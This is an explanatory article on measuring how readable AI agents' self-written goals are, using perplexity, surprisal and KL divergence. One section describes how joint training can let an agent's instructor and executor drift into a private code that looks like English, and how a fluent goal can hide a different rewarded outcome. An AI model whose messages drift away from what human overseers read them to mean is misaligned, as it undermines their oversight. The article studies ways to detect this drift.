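# Measuring Whether People Can Read the Goals That AI Agents Write for Themselves

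## What is an agent-generated goal description, and what makes one readable?

An agent-generated goal description is text in which an AI agent states what it, or a part of it, is to achieve, such as "Slice a yellow potato". Engineers have usually written such goals for agents, but some agents now write their own, practise what they describe, and reward themselves for success. *Language and Culture Internalisation for Human-Like Autotelic AI* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2022) calls these agents autotelic, from the Greek *auto* (self) and *telos* (goal). Their goal descriptions seem to show what the agent is trying to do. They also offer a way to steer it, as *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents* (Sigaud, Akakzia and colleagues, 2021) argues that people could make such agents useful by influencing the goals they choose. Both uses depend on the words meaning the same thing to the person and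 to the agent, and training can make those meanings diverge.

In machine learning, an agent is a program that repeatedly observes its surroundings and chooses an action. Its policy is the rule that turns an observation into an action. A reward is a number that scores what the agent did, and reinforcement learning adjusts the policy so that the agent collects more reward. A trajectory is the step-by-step record of one attempt. A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next token (a word or fragment of a word) in a text, given the text so far.

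In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer fixes one reward in advance. An autotelic agent has many goals, each with its own reward, and its policy receives the current goal along with the observation. Each goal consists of a description and a test for whether a trajectory has achieved it. Many readability problems arise because the description can differ from what the test checks.

### How LMA3 writes and scores its goals

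Early autotelic agents rarely put their goals into words. Most aimed at a target stimulus, such as an image to match. The agent IMAGINE (2020) did use sentences, and it made new goals by recombining parts of old ones. From "cut the apple", "pick the apple" and "cut the parsley", it could make "pick up the parsley". Colas, Teodorescu and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Augmenting Autotelic Agents with Large Language Models* that in a kitchen the same method could produce "open the parsley", which is grammatical but not a goal.

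Their own system, LMA3, used a pretrained language model, the ChatGPT of early 2023, to write the goal descriptions, and the model stayed fixed throughout. The agent acted in a text-only simulated kitchen with seven pieces of furniture, four tools and seven ingredients. It had 25 actions per attempt and no list of tasks. The language model did three jobs.

As a *relabeler*, the model received the trajectory after each attempt and listed up to ten things the agent had achieved, with the step at which each happened. The agent acted at random in its first attempt, so its earliest goals described things it had done by chance. As a *reward function*, the model received a trajectory and a list of goals, and answered yes or no for each. This also provided a check on the relabeler, which might describe things that never happened. Compared with human labels, the reward function erred about 9% of the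 time in each direction. After 4,000 attempts, the model also acted as a *goal generator*. It received the previous trajectory and up to 60 goals that the agent had already reached, then wrote a new goal and split it into two to four subgoals from that list. For example, it split the goal of rearranging a yellow apple and a yellow potato inside the kitchen cupboard into picking up each item and putting each one away.

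In 10,000 attempts, LMA3 accumulated about 9,000 distinct descriptions. Many are clear, but others need interpretation, such as "waste food" and "aim to use all three types of potatoes in the dish". The second leaves open whether aiming is enough. The relabeler's prompt had a large influence on the descriptions. When Colas and colleagues replaced eleven simple examples in it with more elaborate ones, the agent's goals became more varied and more abstract.

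The part of LMA3 that learns is a dictionary, which is much cruder than its language model. For each description, the agent stores the shortest action sequence known to achieve it and replays that sequence when the description comes up again. Any string would work as a key, so "xq7" could retrieve the potato-slicing sequence just as well as "slice a yellow potato" does. The fixed language model ties the descriptions to their English meaning, because it both writes and judges them. Its reward prompt includes a worked example in which the goal "achieved goal: do xx" fails because it does not make sense.

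The agent in *A Song of Ice and Fire* (Teodorescu, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) also explored a text kitchen, but it used a stricter test, counting a goal as achieved only when the exact string appeared in the description of the room. Such a goal cannot drift, because changing a single letter would stop the reward. It can still be odd to read, since "A substance called sodium chloride" gives a stranger no hint that the agent is supposed to bring about a situation in which those words appear.

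### Instructors and executors

LMA3's goal generator writes subgoals for another component to carry out. Many agents that are not autotelic are also split this way, into an instructor that writes a goal and an executor that reads it and acts. *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift* (2021) calls such an agent a "latent language policy".

The two parts may be separate programs or a single one. In *HERAKLES* (2025), a language model picks a subgoal, and a low-level controller pursues it until it succeeds or runs out of steps. In *HiPER* (2026), a single language model decides at every step whether to keep its current subgoal, writes a new one if not, and then chooses an action. The distinction between the parts still matters when one model does both, because the subgoal text comes between two decisions that training adjusts together.

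### Systems of 2025 and 2026

Recent systems differ mainly in who or what checks the goal descriptions. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes an agent that plays video games with a keyboard and mouse. To let it improve without human demonstrations, the team prompted Google's Gemini model to set tasks that looked achievable from the current situation. A second Gemini-based component then scored a video of each attempt against the task from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as success. As in LMA3, general-purpose models both write the goal and interpret it when assigning the reward. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025), a study of open-ended agents, also uses a pretrained model that sets its own task, though it takes prompts and feedback from a user.

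Other systems train the goal writer itself. In the standard arrangement, which *CompassPlay* (2026) sets out, a proposer writes tasks, a solver attempts them several times, and the proposer's reward depends on how often the solver succeeds. Liu, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *Explorer-Zero*, applied this to household chores, simple science experiments and everyday apps. Their proposer explores, settles on a task, carries it out, and submits a one-sentence description. The system saves the resulting state of the environment, and that snapshot becomes the test. The solver sees only the sentence. For a valid task, the proposer earns

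1 − |2p − 1| + 0.3K + 0.3A,

where p is the fraction of eight solver attempts that succeed, K is the number of distinct subtasks the proposer declared, and A is the number of different types of action it used. The first part is largest when the solver succeeds half the time.

No term in that sum measures the wording. If the solver completes a task half the time, the task earns the same reward whether it is hard or its description is unclear. Other parts of the method constrain the wording somewhat. The prompt specifies a concise imperative sentence, simple rules reject any description that names an object or app absent from the proposer's trajectory, and a small penalty discourages the model from moving away from a reference version of itself.

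The descriptions that Liu and colleagues print are still plain English, such as "Put a spoon in the drawer" from an early phase and "Cool a plate and put it in a cabinet" from a later one. However, their proposer went through only 60 to 100 training steps, so this is weak evidence about longer runs. In one case, a description didn't match its test. The subtask called for a new playlist with relevant songs in it, but the proposer declared the subtask before adding any songs, so the saved state was an empty playlist. Nothing suggests that training caused the mismatch, but it shows that a fluent description can be paired with a test for something else and still pass the automatic rules.

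*SCOPE* (2026), which trains models on questions about documents, uses a stricter check. A fixed judge rejects any task with ambiguous references before it reaches the solver.

### Why the wording can drift

Take a kitchen agent with the goal "put the sliced potato in the fridge". Its instructor writes message m in situation s with probability I(m | s). Its executor then takes action a with probability E(a | s, m), and the reward R(s, a) depends only on the situation and the action. The expected reward in that situation is the sum, over all messages and actions, of

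I(m | s) × E(a | s, m) × R(s, a).

The instructor and the executor could both swap the meanings of two messages. The instructor would write "put the sliced apple in the fridge" wherever it used to write "put the sliced potato in the fridge", and vice versa, and the executor would interpret each message as it used to interpret the other. The sum would have the same terms under different labels, so its total would not change. A reward that depends only on the outcome therefore cannot favour English over a private code that works equally well.

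The argument has limits. An agent built on a pretrained language model starts out with English, and the pair loses reward if only one part changes its usage. Usage can therefore drift only if both parts change together, which joint training allows. The symmetry also disappears when something outside the pair interprets the text, as the fixed reward models of LMA3 and SIMA 2 do.

Experiments on related tasks support this worry. In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) had agents that had already learned natural language play a translation game, and found that rewarding only success could make their messages far less like natural language. Language drift is this movement of an agent's text away from human usage during training. *Towards More Human-like AI Communication* (2023), a review of the field, attributes it to combining a supervised language task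 with reinforcement learning.

A planning agent for a text-based crafting game provides evidence more closely related to goals. It is also named SCOPE but is unrelated to the question-answering system. Its subgoals came from a language model and were hard for people to interpret from the start, so they had not drifted. *SCOPE* (2025) reports that replacing them with fully readable, hand-made subgoals raised the success rate by only 2%. An agent may therefore gain little from having readable subgoals, at least in a simple game.

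### Three kinds of drift

The usual classification comes from *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020). In the paper's game, a speaker describes one of two cartoon scenes and a listener has to pick the one described.

*Structural drift* is the loss of grammar and fluency. One of their speakers, trained on reward without any constraint on its language, produced "it is camping camping" and kept repeating the last word.

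*Semantic drift* is the use of words in ways that do not fit their ordinary meaning. For example, one speaker wrote "the tent is in the tree" about a tent on the ground, which is grammatical but false.

*Pragmatic drift* is a gap between what a person takes a message to mean and what the agents take it to mean. It can occur even when the message is fluent and true. One speaker agent could only choose among captions that people had written, and it sent "Mike has a hat". Mike had a hat in both scenes, so a human listener could only guess which scene the speaker meant, but the listener agent that had trained with the speaker chose correctly. Lazaridou and colleagues suggest that the pair had given the caption an extra meaning, perhaps that the hat was yellow, or even that the image was darker.

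These definitions were made for pictures, and a goal has no picture to compare it with. The natural substitute is the outcome that earns the reward. With that change, the kitchen goal can drift in three ways:

- "fridge the in potato sliced put the", a scrambled string that still earns its reward for a sliced potato in the fridge (structural drift);
- "put the sliced apple in the fridge", when the reward still comes for the potato (semantic drift);
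- "tidy the kitchen", which the agent privately treats as "move the knife" (pragmatic drift).

One way to tell semantic from pragmatic drift is to check whether the description is true of the rewarded outcome. The apple sentence is false because no apple is in the fridge, so its drift is semantic. Putting the knife back in its drawer arguably does make the kitchen a little tidier, so the drift in that description is pragmatic. The distinction is not sharp, because an agent rewarded for moving the knife onto the floor has hardly tidied anything. LMA3 produced a harmless version of the kitchen goal, "tidy up the kitchen by putting the knife in the cutlery drawer". If that sentence ended after "kitchen" and the test for reward stayed the same, a reader could no longer tell what the agent is trying to do.

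### Four senses of "readable"

People who call a goal readable may mean any of four things.

A goal is *fluent* if it looks like ordinary language. Judging this takes only the text.

A goal is *understood* if a person's idea of what it means matches the agent's. The agent's meaning can be inferred either from the outcomes that earn the reward or from the behaviour that the text produces. These often differ because the executor makes a mistake in carrying out the goal. If it drops the potato on the way to the fridge, for example, the goal description may still be sound. The reward condition is therefore the better standard where one exists.

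A goal is *executable* if a person can bring about the rewarded outcome from the text alone. Doing so does not prove that the person understood the goal. Someone told to tidy the kitchen will probably put the knife away along with everything else, and so pass the agent's test without guessing what it was.

A goal is *agreed upon* if independent readers interpret it the same way. Measuring agreement compares readers only with each other, so they can all agree and still be wrong about the agent's goal.

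Whether a kitchen goal counts as readable depends on which of the four senses is used. The entries below come from the definitions and common sense, not from tests.

| Goal description | What earns the reward | Fluent | Understood | Executable | Agreed upon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| put the sliced potato in the fridge | sliced potato in the fridge | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| fridge the in potato sliced put the | sliced potato in the fridge | no | probably, after some puzzling | probably | probably |
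| put the sliced apple in the fridge | sliced potato in the fridge | yes | no | no, the wrong food goes in | yes |
| tidy the kitchen | the knife has moved | yes | no | often, by luck | only loosely |

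## What does perplexity say about the wording of a goal?

Perplexity measures how predictable a text is under a language model. To compute it for a goal description, a researcher picks a reference language model, meaning a fixed model whose probabilities stand in for normal human usage. The model gives each token of the goal a probability, based on the tokens before it. For a goal of N tokens with probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_N,

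perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N).

A perplexity of 4 means that the tokens were, on average, as hard for the model to predict as a choice among four equally likely tokens. The lowest possible value is 1, for text that the model predicts with certainty.

Surprisal expresses the same information in bits. A token with probability p has a surprisal of −log₂ p, so a token with probability 1/4 has a surprisal of 2 bits. Perplexity is 2 raised to the power of the average surprisal.

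The table works through three kitchen goals. The probabilities are invented, and each word counts as one token.

| Goal | Invented probabilities | Average surprisal | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| put potatoes in the fridge | 0.2, 0.1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.4 | 2.0 bits | 4.0 |
| put fridge the potatoes in | 0.2, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05, 0.01 | 6.0 bits | 63 |
| potatoes potatoes potatoes potatoes potatoes | 0.01, 0.4, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9 | 1.7 bits | 3.3 |

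The probabilities of the plain goal multiply to 0.001. The fifth root of that is about 0.25, so the perplexity is about 1 divided by 0.25, or 4. Scrambling the words raises the perplexity about sixteenfold, so the measure easily detects this kind of structural drift. However, the goal that just repeats one word has the lowest perplexity. The first "potatoes" is improbable, but each repetition makes another more likely.

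Real language models also give repeated text lower perplexity. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) tested GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released that year, and found that the probability of a phrase rose with every repetition for the vast majority of phrases tested. *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2022) took 2,786 passages from good Wikipedia articles and repeated the last ten tokens of each passage three times. The average perplexity under GPT-2 fell from 412 to 14, though some of that fall comes from the added length.

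Repetition scores poorly under some models. In the picture game that introduced the three kinds of drift, Lazaridou and colleagues measured structural drift by the total log probability of a message under a pretrained language model. The speaker that kept repeating "camping" averaged −442, compared with about −9 for a plain captioning model. Part of the gap is due to length, since the total falls as a message gets longer, but the pretrained model evidently did not assign the repetition a high probability.

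In work on autotelic agents, Colas and colleagues use "perplexity" in a different sense. They apply it to the whole collection of goals that LMA3 discovered, where a high value means that the goals are diverse. It doesn't measure how any one goal is worded.

### Choices that change the score

The reference model must not be trained on the agent's messages, because it would then learn the agent's private code and give it a low perplexity. A common choice is the agent's language model as it was before training. Reinforcement learning does not always raise perplexity under that model. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) reports that training on problems with checkable answers made a model's responses increasingly predictable to the base model it started from. A low or falling score is therefore weak evidence that the wording has stayed the same, since the agent may be using fewer of the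 phrasings it started with.

The reference model may also have drifted. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) needed a stand-in for human language to study the written reasoning of language models. They tested whether three models trained to follow instructions could follow the reasoning, without computing perplexity, and averaged the results. They argued that three different models were very unlikely to have drifted in the same way. Averaging is a sensible precaution, but it would not remove a bias that all three models share, for instance from similar training data.

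Rare words raise the score even when they are correct. Suppose the plain goal had been "put celeriac in the fridge", and the model gave "celeriac" a probability of 0.0001 where it gave "potatoes" 0.1. The perplexity would go from 4 to about 16, although the goal is just as clear to anyone who knows the vegetable. One remedy is to subtract what the words would score from their frequency alone. The syntactic log-odds ratio, or SLOR, does this:

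SLOR = (ln p(S) − ln p_u(S)) / N,

where p(S) is the probability of the sentence under the language model and p_u(S) is the product of the frequencies of its words. If celeriac is a thousand times rarer than potatoes in ordinary text, the two goals get the same SLOR.

Another remedy is to give the model a description of the environment before the goal. Each probability in the formula then also depends on that description, as in the version that *OPERA* (2026) uses to train models on open-ended writing. If the description mentions celeriac, the word is no longer surprising in the goal. But this also favors goals that copy the description. Given the room description, the earlier goal "A substance called sodium chloride" would get a very low perplexity without becoming any clearer.

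Perplexity depends heavily on the length of a text, because the first few tokens have little before them to make them predictable. In the Wikipedia passages, Wang and colleagues found that most texts under about 25 tokens had perplexities between 100 and 1,000, with a very wide spread, and that scores became stable only above about 100 tokens. One of their examples, a ten-token sentence about the emperor Nero's obsession with popularity, has a perplexity of 188 by itself. When it follows another sentence about Nero, its perplexity is roughly 40, judging by the scores they give for the preceding sentence and for the pair. Most goal descriptions are shorter than 25 tokens, which is the range where perplexity is least stable.

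When Wang and colleagues removed the final punctuation mark from each text, average perplexity rose from 169 to 280. An agent that leaves out full stops could therefore appear to have drifted from one that uses them.

### Comparing with goals that people write

No single perplexity value separates readable text from unreadable text. Holtzman and colleagues found a perplexity of 12 for human-written web text under the large version of GPT-2. Wang and colleagues used a model of the same size and found an average of 412 for Wikipedia text, which was also written by people. The model had already processed an opening paragraph before each web passage, but it had no context for the Wikipedia passages, and a few extreme values raised the Wikipedia average.

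A researcher can get around this by asking people to write goals for the same situations, in the same format and at about the same length, scoring them with the same model, and checking whether the agent's goals fall within the human range. Suppose that people's kitchen goals average 2.5 bits of surprisal per token, with a standard deviation of 0.5 (these numbers are invented too). The plain goal, at 2.0 bits, is one standard deviation below the human average, which is unremarkable. The scrambled goal is seven standard deviations above the average. The repeated word is only about one and a half below, so it would probably pass. If the agent repeated "potatoes" ten times instead of five, and the model assigned each extra one a probability of 0.95, the average would drop to 0.9 bits, more than three standard deviations below the human average. A human baseline can therefore catch long loops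 if the researcher treats unusually low scores as a warning, as well as high ones.

Holtzman and colleagues argue for this two-sided approach. They had GPT-2 continue web pages using several methods of choosing each next token. Always taking the most probable token produced text with a perplexity of 1.5, and 74% of the passages ended in a loop. Sampling from all the model's probabilities produced text with a perplexity of 23 that was often incoherent. Their method, nucleus sampling, drops the least likely tokens and samples from the rest. Its text had a perplexity of 13, close to the human value of 12, and it scored best when they compared the methods using human ratings combined with statistical measures.

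A perplexity score in the human range doesn't guarantee that a goal is coherent or accurate. Holtzman and colleagues could also tune other sampling methods to match human perplexity, but the resulting text had problems with coherence. Perplexity in its ordinary form uses only the text, so it doesn't measure whether a fluent goal matches what earns the reward.

### Is predictable text easier to read?

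Psycholinguists have directly tested surprisal theory, the idea that a word's difficulty is proportional to its surprisal. If the theory is right, a goal with low perplexity should be quick to read.

Average surprisal predicts how easy ordinary prose is to read fairly well. In *Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods*, Gruteke Klein, Frenkel and colleagues (2025) analysed the eye movements of 638 adults who read news paragraphs in either the original or a simplified version. For each way of scoring a text, they checked whether the change in score between the two versions predicted the change in reading ease, measured by how long people looked at words, how often they skipped them and how often they looked back. Average surprisal tended to be the best predictor, ahead of traditional readability formulas, two commercial systems used in education,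 and ratings from six large language models, including GPT-5.

Perplexity did well on whole passages, but surprisal did better overall, probably because reading time follows the logarithm of a word's probability and perplexity undoes the logarithm. Average surprisal is therefore the better number to report when comparing how easy goals are to read.

The surprisal values in that study came from a very small language model, with 70 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Larger models predict text more accurately, but their surprisal values often predict reading times less well. Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, compared 17 models from three families, ranging from about 124 million to 66 billion parameters. They used reading times from 181 people reading stories and 10 people reading newspaper editorials.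 In every family, the predictions of reading times got worse with each increase in model size.

The larger models mispredicted reading times mainly on names, nouns and adjectives. They had been trained on so much text that they could predict words that still slowed people down. *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best* (Oh, 2023) found that most models of a modern size predicted reading times best early in training, at around two billion tokens, and then got worse. *The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal* (2025) concludes that the larger models' poorer fit is not caused by test passages appearing in their training data. *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly* (2025) finds that larger models also do worse at predicting brain scans.

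A newer explanation is that readers rely on much simpler statistics than large models do. Michaelov and Levy (2026), in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, point out that people usually spend less than a quarter of a second on a word, so their eyes must start moving on before the brain has fully processed the context. In data from 470 readers, the frequency of a word, or of a word together with the one before it, predicted reading time better than the frequencies of longer sequences. Language models also fitted reading times best at the stage of training when their predictions most resembled these simple frequencies.

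If these results carry over to goals, perplexity from a large reference model will understate the difficulty of specialist wording. The model may assign a low perplexity to "deglaze the pan with verjuice", while a person who has never cooked has to stop twice. A small model is probably better for estimating reading effort, although none of these studies tested goal descriptions. The advantage of small models also shrinks when the content is held constant. Gruteke Klein and colleagues compared 32 models and found that model choice mattered much less for pairs of original and simplified texts than for unrelated texts. So a researcher comparing two wordings of the same goal has less reason to worry about which model to use.

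Reading times are harder to predict for sentences that mislead the reader. In "The girl fed the lamb was upset", most people first take the girl to be feeding the lamb, and have to reinterpret the sentence when they reach "was". *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (Timkey, Dillon and Linzen, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which this misreading slowed readers by more than 300 milliseconds over three words. The delay predicted from the surprisal of those words under GPT-2 was only about 8 milliseconds.

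Timkey and colleagues suspected that language models keep more interpretations of a sentence open than people can. They tested this with a model that parses each sentence explicitly, reducing the number of parses it could keep from a thousand down to one. The predicted reading delays grew but stayed far below human ones. The researchers concluded that a further process, such as reanalysing the sentence, must account for most of the delay. *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects* (2026) disputes the need for a further process, because models fine-tuned on garden-path sentences can match human delays through surprisal alone. On either view, an off-the-shelf model's perplexity may hardly reflect the difficulty of a goal such as "put the potato on the plate in the fridge", which can lead a reader to take the plate as the destination at first.

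### When text is too predictable

Readability involves more than reading speed, and people do not rate the most predictable text highest. Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020), in *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, had 146 crowdworkers rate 100 continuations of short prompts, chosen to cover a wide range of probabilities under GPT-2. Ratings rose with probability up to a log probability of about −58, then fell. For the study's 30-token texts, that is a perplexity of about 7, assuming natural logarithms. In one example about an American football team, a nonsensical continuation had a very low probability, and a reasonable one had a log probability of −74. A continuation that repeated the prompt had a log probability of −14, or a perplexity of about 1.6.

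Zhang and colleagues call this the *likelihood trap*. It rarely affects ordinary sampling, where less than 0.5% of the model's output lay beyond the turning point. It matters more when a system searches for probable text, as an agent does if its reward includes a fluency score.

Holtzman and colleagues suggest that people prefer less probable text because speakers avoid stating the obvious, so normal language keeps moving away from the most predictable words. The picture game fits this idea. Lazaridou and colleagues' captioning model described the target picture without taking the other picture into account. Its most probable captions averaged −8.6 in log probability, and human listeners chose the right picture 78% of the time. Another speaker picked from the same model's captions the one that best separated the two pictures. Its messages were less probable, at −10.0, but people succeeded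 86% of the time. A goal description also needs to separate the intended outcome from others that the reader might bring about. "Put the knife in the cutlery drawer" is more useful for this than "tidy the kitchen", even though it may well be less predictable.

Loops remain a problem with newer models. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (2024) used the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to score text from smaller models whose internal workings the researchers had altered. Perplexity did not agree with the researchers' coherence ratings, and they attributed the disagreement to repetitive text. *DharmaOCR* (2026), which concerns models that transcribe documents, still describes repetition as a problem with no single cause or direct fix. A separate count of repeated phrases is easy to run alongside perplexity.

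### Readability formulas

Readability formulas are older and need no language model. The best known is the Flesch-Kincaid grade level, which estimates the American school grade needed to understand a text:

0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59.

Researchers derived the Flesch-Kincaid formula in 1975 from tests of 531 US Navy personnel reading passages from training manuals (Tanprasert and Kauchak, 2021, *Flesch-Kincaid is Not a Text Simplification Evaluation Metric*). People had written those passages, so the formula did not need to detect broken grammar.

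This makes the formula a poor test for drift. "Put potatoes in the fridge" has five words and seven syllables, which gives a grade of 2.9. The scrambled version has the same words, so it gets the same grade. Repeating "potatoes" five times gives a grade of 21.8, but only because the word is long. "Put put put put put" scores −1.8, which is below first-grade level.

Tanprasert and Kauchak show that small edits can sharply change the readability score of longer texts. They inserted a full stop at a random place in every sentence produced by a text simplification system, and the average grade fell from 5.0 to 1.4. When they also replaced the longest word in each sentence with "the", it fell to 0.2. Readability formulas can still flag goals with long words or long sentences, but perplexity is clearly better for an agent that may have stopped writing normal English.

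## What does KL divergence measure, and can it be computed against human language?

Perplexity scores one goal at a time. Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, compares two whole distributions, such as all the goals that an agent might write for a task and all the goals that people might write for it, each with its probability. For distributions P and Q over the same texts, the divergence from P to Q is

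KL(P ‖ Q) = sum over all texts x of P(x) × ln(P(x) / Q(x)).

Each term is the log of how much more probable a text is under P than under Q, weighted by how often P produces it. The sum is in nats because the logarithms are natural (one nat is about 1.44 bits). It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, with no upper limit. Swapping P and Q usually changes the value.

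### A worked example in both directions

Suppose that people who want a knife back in its drawer write "put away the knife" 70% of the time and "stow the knife" 30% of the time. The agent writes the same two goals 10% and 90% of the time. From agent to people, the divergence is

0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.7) + 0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.3) ≈ 0.79 nats.

From people to agent, it is

0.7 × ln(0.7 / 0.1) + 0.3 × ln(0.3 / 0.9) ≈ 1.03 nats.

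KL divergence depends on the direction in which it is measured. The divergence from people to agent is large when the agent rarely writes something that people often write, while the divergence from agent to people is large when the agent often writes something that people rarely write. The difference between the two directions is clearer with more extreme agents.

| What the agent writes | People to agent | Agent to people |
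|---|---|---|
| the same mix as people | 0 | 0 |
| "put away" 10%, "stow" 90% | 1.03 | 0.79 |
| always "put away" | infinite | 0.36 |
| half the time the same mix as people, half the time a string that people never write | 0.69 | infinite |

Papers often call the two directions forward and reverse. In *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (2026), forward KL runs from the fixed distribution to the one being trained (here, from people to agent). *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the forward direction as mass-covering, because a model that minimises it must give some probability to everything in the data. The reverse direction is mode-seeking, because a model can keep it low by using only a few common phrasings.

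The divergence from agent to people is usually more useful for measuring readability. In the other direction, an agent that writes gibberish half the time has a lower divergence than one that merely prefers the word "stow".

The divergence of 0.79 nats shows that the agent chooses between phrasings differently from people, not that either knife goal is hard to read, since both are perfectly clear. A researcher can take the log ratio for a single goal, which is 1.10 for "stow" and −1.95 for "put away", but it only shows that the agent uses "stow" more often than people do and "put away" less often.

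KL divergence corrects one fault of perplexity, which is that a model can lower its perplexity just by writing less varied text. Kornhardt, Piening and colleagues (2026) point out in *SOL* that the average surprisal of a model's texts under a reference is the entropy of the model's output, which is low when the output is repetitive, plus its divergence from the reference. An agent that always writes "put away the knife" has an average surprisal of 0.36 nats under people's own probabilities, while people's goals average 0.61. Perplexity would rank this agent above people, even though its divergence is 0.36 nats and theirs is zero. When Kornhardt and colleagues replaced more and more of a text sample with copies of a single passage, its perplexity fell.

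### Estimating the divergence from samples

The formula sums over every possible text, which is too many to list, so researchers have the agent write a sample of goals and average their log ratios. A sample of nine "stow" goals and one "put away" goal would give the exact answer, 0.79. A sample with one goal of each kind would give −0.42, although a true divergence is never negative.

Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, reduce this noise by calculating the divergence exactly at each step, which is possible because a researcher can list every possible next token. Their method adds up these exact values along each sampled text, then averages over the texts. The estimate is never negative, and its variance is never higher than that of the simple average.

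They tested it on GPT-2 before and after training the model to write positive film reviews. Their method and the simple average both gave 6.76 nats, so a typical text from the trained model was about 860 times as probable under that model as under the original. With one sample per prompt, the standard deviation was 0.11 nats for their method and 0.16 for the simple average. A method that many training libraries use gave 6.28, with a standard deviation of 2.54.

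The documentation for a version of that last method, PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, warns that the sampled tokens must come from the distribution on the left of the formula. With tokens from anywhere else, the result is still a positive number, but it doesn't estimate the KL divergence in either direction. A researcher therefore can't simply use goals from an earlier stage of training to estimate how far the current agent has drifted.

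### When two goals swap meanings

KL divergence can detect different things depending on what the probabilities describe. The crudest option is to compare how often each token occurs overall. "Fridge the in potato sliced put the" then has zero divergence from "Put the sliced potato in the fridge" because both contain the same words.

Jiao, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, measured both overall token frequencies and how predictable each token was in context, because text with similar token frequencies can still be unpredictable. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics, with a frozen copy of the starting model taking over at random between words, and compared the trained model's reasoning with the starting model's. Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, this method brought token frequencies 37% closer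 to the starting model's, on a symmetric measure related to KL divergence. The reasoning's average surprisal under the starting model, which measures how unpredictable the tokens were in context, fell by only 8.6%.

Probabilities over whole goals take word order into account, but they don't capture meaning. Suppose that half of an agent's tasks are to put a sliced potato in the fridge and half are to put a sliced apple there. People name the right food 98% of the time and the wrong one otherwise. The agent has swapped the goals, so it names the wrong food 98% of the time. Across all tasks, people and the agent both write each goal half the time, so the divergence is zero in both directions. No other comparison of the two collections of text could reveal a difference, because they have the same distribution.

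Unequal frequencies help only a little. If 60% of the tasks involved the potato, the swap would produce a divergence of about 0.07 nats.

The swap becomes obvious when the researcher compares the distributions separately for each task. For the potato, people write the potato goal with probability 0.98 and the agent with probability 0.02, so the divergence is

0.98 × ln(0.98 / 0.02) + 0.02 × ln(0.02 / 0.98) ≈ 3.74 nats.

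The apple gives the same value.

For this to work, the reference must depend on which outcome earns the reward. A description of the room is not enough, because if both foods are on the counter, people could sensibly write either goal. The researcher would need to tell people, or the reference model, which outcome counts as success and then record how they describe it. This would also reveal when an agent writes "tidy the kitchen" although the reward is for moving the knife, since few people would describe that outcome so vaguely.

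### The missing human probabilities

The examples so far assume the human probabilities are known, but in practice nobody knows them. *On the Usefulness of Embeddings, Clusters and Strings for Text Generator Evaluation* (Pimentel, Meister and Cotterell, 2022) explains what a researcher can calculate from a collection of human texts instead.

For the divergence from people to agent, the researcher can average the agent's surprisal at goals that people wrote. This average equals the divergence plus the entropy of human language, which is unknown but the same for every agent. In the knife example, the average is 1.64 nats. For an agent that used the two phrases equally often, it would be 0.69 nats. The researcher could work out that the second agent's divergence is 0.95 nats lower, but not that the two divergences are 1.03 and 0.08 nats.

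KL divergence from agent to people is better at detecting gibberish than the divergence in the other direction, but it is harder to estimate. Calculating it requires the probability that people would write each goal the agent writes, and a sample of human goals does not provide those probabilities.

Nucleus sampling, described earlier, causes a problem when the divergence is measured from people to agent. It gives the least likely tokens a probability of zero, so there are texts the agent cannot produce. Pimentel and colleagues note that if people ever write one of those texts, the divergence is infinite, however good the agent's own writing is.

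One solution is to ask many people to respond to the same context. In *Predict the Next Word*, Ilia and Aziz (2024) used 2,687 passage openings. About 40 people had supplied the next word for each opening. They compared distributions by total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with nothing in common. The agent and the people in the knife example are 0.6 apart. When Ilia and Aziz split the people for each opening into two groups, the groups differed by 0.42 on average. GPT-2 differed from people by 0.64, and the ChatGPT of the time by 0.76.

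Forty people were therefore too few to estimate the distribution of even one word accurately, and a goal has several words. The gap between people and models also matters for any language model used as the reference. GPT-2 and that version of ChatGPT are old, but *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026) still describes large language models as differing meaningfully from people in the words they produce. *surprisal is Not a Theory* (2026) reports that GPT-2 and people agree less on improbable words, possibly in part because so few people supply them. This is a problem for KL divergence, which can change greatly when a small probability is slightly wrong.

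Another solution is to group similar texts and compare how often human and machine texts fall into each group. *MAUVE* (2021) describes a widely used score that does this. A language model turns each text into a list of numbers, an algorithm sorts the texts into clusters, and the score combines KL divergences between the human and machine cluster frequencies. Pimentel and colleagues found that comparing clusters matched human ratings better than comparing strings did. However, when they deleted every "a", "an" and "the" from human-written articles, the divergence barely changed, and the damaged text still scored closer to human writing than the largest GPT-2's output did.

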